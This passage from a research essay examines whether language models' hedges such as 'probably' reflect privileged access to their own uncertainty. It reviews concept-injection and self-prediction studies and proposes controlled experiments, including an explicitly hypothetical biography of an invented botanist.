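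Some apparent self-reports fail even the condition of privileged access. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama models short descriptions of actions, each with a label computed from the model's own hidden states, and the models learned from these examples to label new descriptions. Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict these labels from the input embeddings alone, the numbers that stand for each token before the model processes it in context. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the hidden states, these classifiers matched or outperformed the models.

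Other labels came from a probe for ethical violations. The researchers shuffled the probe's training labels so that its output no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

They found the same weakness in a study where models predicted how strongly their hidden states favoured their own knowledge or a false claim in the prompt. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", chose the right one of three labels 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models themselves. A classifier given only the name of an obscure bridge might likewise predict a model's hedges.

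### The dispute over injected concepts

An experiment can guarantee privileged access by changing the model's activations without changing its input. Lindsey (2025) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey defines introspective awareness functionally, by what a model's reports depend on rather than whether the model has experiences. To qualify, a model's description of its internal state must be accurate and causally depend on that state. The state must influence the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written, and the description must come from an internal representation of the state, not from a bare impulse to produce a certain word.

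Lindsey told the models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to the activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. There were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and the same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly demonstrate the required internal representation.

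Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to hedging. Lindsey forced the model's reply to be an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before that reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. The text was identical in both conditions, so the model's judgment of its own output depended on an earlier internal state.

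Critics accept that models sometimes detect an injection but doubt that they identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the best layer, but its rate of correct naming did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong identifications, 74.8% were "apple". They conclude that the model detects something unusual and fills in the content by default.

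Singh and colleagues suspect that models don't specifically detect injections either. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. When Gemma 3 27B had to choose between "injected" and "not injected", it chose "injected" in 48.5% of these trials, 10.9% of trials with a real injection, and none of the ordinary trials.

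That result alone is not conclusive, because the model could not answer that the prompt was the unusual part. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option for manipulation through the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B labelled real injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time. They consider this a failure. But the same model labelled only 17.3% of the prompt manipulations as injections, so its answers partly distinguished the two conditions. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

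Results also depend on the kind of intervention. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations in eight open models and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, with a pooled AUROC of 0.5007, although probes in two of the models detected the change with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. One model, Qwen2.5 7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated less confidence after an intervention (AUROC 0.647).

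Ferrara's result complicates testing hedges by intervening on activations, because any disturbance may lower a model's stated confidence. If a model hedges a date after someone alters its activations, the hedge could reflect an unusual internal state rather than uncertainty about the date.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

Privileged access should also help a model predict its own behaviour better than other models can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not written, such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. The models had to answer without reasoning in text. The researchers trained each model on facts about its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same facts.

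On tasks absent from training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the advantage. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), though that training included no questions about the model itself.

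Xiao and colleagues found that the advantage largely disappears when the question is whether an answer is right. Ashuach and colleagues detected a small advantage on factual questions. It grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which would fit retrieval from a memory that differs between models.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Binder and colleagues point out that whether an answer is true depends on the world, to which the model has no direct access. How much its answers vary, however, is a fact about the model. In their experiments, the training examples showed Llama only its most likely reply, yet its predictions also came to reflect how often it would give other replies. On one task, the mean deviation between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for an outside model. Experiments on hedging should therefore test whether it tracks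 the variation in a model's answers before testing whether it tracks their truth.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own reply through self-simulation, which means partly computing the reply and then reading off the property. This would explain why their models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Self-simulation might be easier for a hedge in a biography, because the model needs to anticipate only the next date rather than the whole text. Singh and colleagues add that self-simulation would count as privileged access but not as second-order computation.

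A self-prediction advantage isn't conclusive either. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models with different training data can differ in ways that mimic such an advantage. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more helpful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other model families, even when those models were stronger.

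### Five experiments on hedges

The cheapest experiment tries to predict hedges from outside. Another model reads the prompt and the answer up to each claim, with earlier hedges removed, and estimates how likely a hedge is. The researchers then check whether the writing model's own uncertainty improves the prediction:

log-odds of a hedge = a + b × outside prediction + c × own uncertainty,

where own uncertainty is, for example, one minus sampling consistency, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. A value of c clearly above zero means that the hedges carry information about the writing model that the outside model missed. The researchers shouldn't replace own uncertainty with a probe trained to predict hedges from the writing model's activations. Those activations produce the hedge, so the probe would succeed on any of the three views.

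A value near zero would be harder to interpret, because both models may be unsure about the same bridges. The comparison should therefore focus on claims where the two models differ in consistency.

Researchers can test for a causal link by altering an internal uncertainty signal while keeping the text fixed. The state swaps in Gemma did this for requested confidence ratings, and steering similarly affected words such as "wait" in reasoning traces. To test hedges, researchers would give the model the same half-written answer twice, with different confidence states, and compare how likely the next word is to be "probably".

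This matters most for models trained to express confidence, because accurate reports can rest on the wrong signal. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report internal quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the activation with another value, the reports often failed to follow it, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the activation from other signals that usually accompany it, which the paper calls causal bypass. Including replaced values in training removed most of the problem:

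loss = w × error on natural values + (1 − w) × error on replaced values,

plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. A model trained on its own samples could have the same fault and hedge in the right places without using its uncertainty.

Adding a vector to a model's activations to change its confidence can also disturb the model in general, and that disturbance alone might make it hedge. Researchers should therefore compare the vector with random vectors that disrupt the output equally, and should test whether raising confidence removes hedges as well as whether lowering it adds them. If any disturbance makes the model hedge, a vector meant to raise confidence will add hedges too.

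The opposite experiment changes the style and keeps the distribution of answers fixed. Song and colleagues' temperature study had this form, and the reports followed the style of the sentence. To test hedges this way, the same model could write about a bridge in the style of a brisk guidebook and in the style of a cautious historian. Repeated samples would have to confirm that each date appears equally often in both styles, since an instruction about tone might also change the facts.

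The number of hedges would almost certainly change, but people also adapt their tone to the occasion, so this change would be little evidence either way. If the hedges reflect self-monitoring, the claims hedged most in the guidebook should also be hedged most in the historian's version, and they should be the least consistent ones.

A model might hedge more about obscure subjects out of habit. To rule this out, researchers could compare how much it hedges on the opening dates of two bridges of the same kind and period. Other models should get both dates right equally often, but the tested model should give a consistent date for only one. A stronger test would add a second model with the reverse pattern and check whether each model hedges more on the date it gives inconsistently.

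Using the same samples to select such pairs and to measure their uncertainty can bias the measurement. If only 8 of 20 samples agree on a date, the low agreement may be partly due to chance, and agreement will tend to be higher in the next 20. Researchers should choose the pairs with one set of samples and measure uncertainty with another.

In the most demanding experiment, researchers move the doubt from one claim to another within a long answer and check whether the hedge moves too. The table gives the predictions for all five experiments. These predictions are tendencies because each view has weaker and stronger versions.

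| Experiment | Readout view | Style view | Separate-signal view | Run so far, and on what output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict hedges from outside | Own uncertainty improves the prediction | Own uncertainty adds almost nothing | Readiness to commit, or another named variable, adds more than the best error signal | In part: predictions of correctness for short answers (Ashuach and colleagues) and paragraphs (Xiao and colleagues) |
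| Alter the signal, keep the text | Hedges follow the signal both ways | Hedges hardly change | Hedges follow the other variable more than the error signal | In part: ratings of short answers (Kumaran and colleagues) and "wait" in reasoning traces (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Change the style, keep the answers | The number of hedges may change, but the same claims remain the most hedged | Number and placement follow the style | Placement can change while a probe still ranks the claims the same way | In part: scores for short answers after praise or criticism (Zhang and colleagues), and reports of temperature (Song and colleagues) |
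| Match known and unknown facts | More hedges on the unknown fact | Equal hedging | A probe separates the facts better than hedges do | In part: correctness probes on short questions that two models answer differently (Ashuach and colleagues) |
| Move the doubt in a long answer | The hedge moves with the doubt | The hedge stays with the same kind of claim | Samples or a probe follow the doubt better than hedges do | In part: prompted flags in paragraphs, without an intervention (Yang and colleagues), and locating an altered sentence in a list (Rubin and colleagues, below) |

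None of the studies in the last column examined unprompted hedges in a long answer. The studies of reasoning traces come closest, but a "wait" after an answer serves a different purpose from a "probably" before a date.

### A biography with one known date

Suppose researchers invent a botanist called Clara Voss and write 40 short articles about her. Half mention the year of her birth and half the year of her death. They make two copies of one model and train each on its own version of the articles. In copy A's version, every article about her birth gives 1861, but the articles about her death give four different years, each in five articles. In copy B's version, the death year is always 1924 and the birth year varies. All the articles state the years flatly, so neither copy can pick up hedges from them.

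Both copies then receive the same request for a 600-word biography, a hundred times each. An outside model that sees only the request has no information about which date is doubtful. The subject and the obscurity of her name are the same for both copies, and the two dates appeared equally often in each copy's training text. Before looking at any hedges, the researchers ask each copy short questions to confirm that its answers vary for the intended date and agree for the other.

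They can then calculate how far the hedges moved:

M = ½ × [(birth hedged in B − birth hedged in A) + (death hedged in A − death hedged in B)],

where each term is the share of mentions that carry a hedge. M is 1 if the hedges follow the doubt perfectly. These are three invented outcomes:

| Pattern | Copy A: birth, death | Copy B: birth, death | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges follow the doubt | 10%, 50% | 40%, 20% | 0.30 |
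| Death years always get more hedges | 10%, 50% | 10%, 50% | 0 |
| Copy B is more cautious about everything | 10%, 50% | 30%, 70% | 0 |

Copy A looks the same in every row. A researcher with only that copy would see hedges on the doubtful date and might conclude that the model monitors its uncertainty. Comparing it with copy B shows that a habit of hedging about deaths would produce the same figures.

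The researchers should count omissions in the same way. If each copy tends to leave out its doubtful date, few of the remaining mentions will need a hedge. Doubt would then affect what the biography includes, as the commitment account suggests, but M would not capture this effect.

Earlier sentences can also interfere, for instance if a copy has already given Voss's age at death. A second measurement can avoid this by comparing the probability of words such as "around" or "probably" when both copies are given the same text up to the point where a date is due. This would also help if the copies hardly ever hedge, because with hedges on only 2% of dates, M would be close to zero whichever explanation is correct.

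Training on conflicting articles also has a drawback, because Copy A may hedge after learning that accounts of Voss's death disagree, not necessarily because it has assessed its own memory. A variant of the test could mention the date of death only once in the training articles, with nothing contradicting it, so that the copy remembers the date poorly but has never seen conflicting accounts.

Altering activations at one of the two dates would avoid the extra training but bring back the problem of general disturbance. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to one of nine sentences in a prompt and asked OLMo 3 32B which one had been altered. The released base model was right 89.6% of the time. But a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time in the untrained network, compared with 11.1% by chance, so the architecture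 alone preserves some information about where a disturbance occurred. A hedge that moved to the altered date might reflect only that information. Again, the best control is a vector that should make the model surer.

### Outcomes that would count against each view

It would count against the readout view if M stayed near zero in models that hedge often, even after researchers had confirmed with both samples and probes that the models' doubt had changed. One such result would not refute the view, since the hedges might follow an internal state that neither measure captures. But this defence becomes less plausible as researchers alter more signals without changing the hedges.

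A clearly positive M would count against the style view, as would hedges that changed with a confidence signal in both directions while the text stayed the same. A defender of the style view could reply that the model has only learned the convention of writing "around" when several years are plausible in the next position. That may well be true, but a defender who says this gives up the claim that hedges have little connection to the model's state.

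The separate-signal view is the hardest to refute because its supporters can always propose another variable. They should name one in advance, such as the readiness to stand by an answer, and say how to measure it. The view would then lose support if hedges predicted errors as well as the best probe did, or if nobody could change the proposed variable and the error signal independently. To show that the model has a better error signal than its hedges express, supporters also need a probe that does more than recognise difficult questions.

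A model whose hedges passed all five experiments would still not meet the strict standard of Singh and colleagues. The hedges would show privileged access, but a hidden state that encodes four competing years could directly raise the probability of "around" without representing that the model is guessing. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a representation that generalises across different forms of the state it is supposed to represent, that other processes use (for hedging or calibration, for instance), and that can be distinguished from the cue that normally activates it.

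The obvious cue for hedging is the spread of possible answers, which a test can separate from ignorance. If a model has learned thirty plants that Voss described and is asked to name one, its answers will vary even though all of them are correct. If it is asked what year she moved to Lisbon and has no information about the move, it might write 1890 every time because that year is typical for such a story. A mechanism that responds only to spread would hedge the plant and state the year flatly, while one that represents guessing should hedge the year and state the plant flatly.
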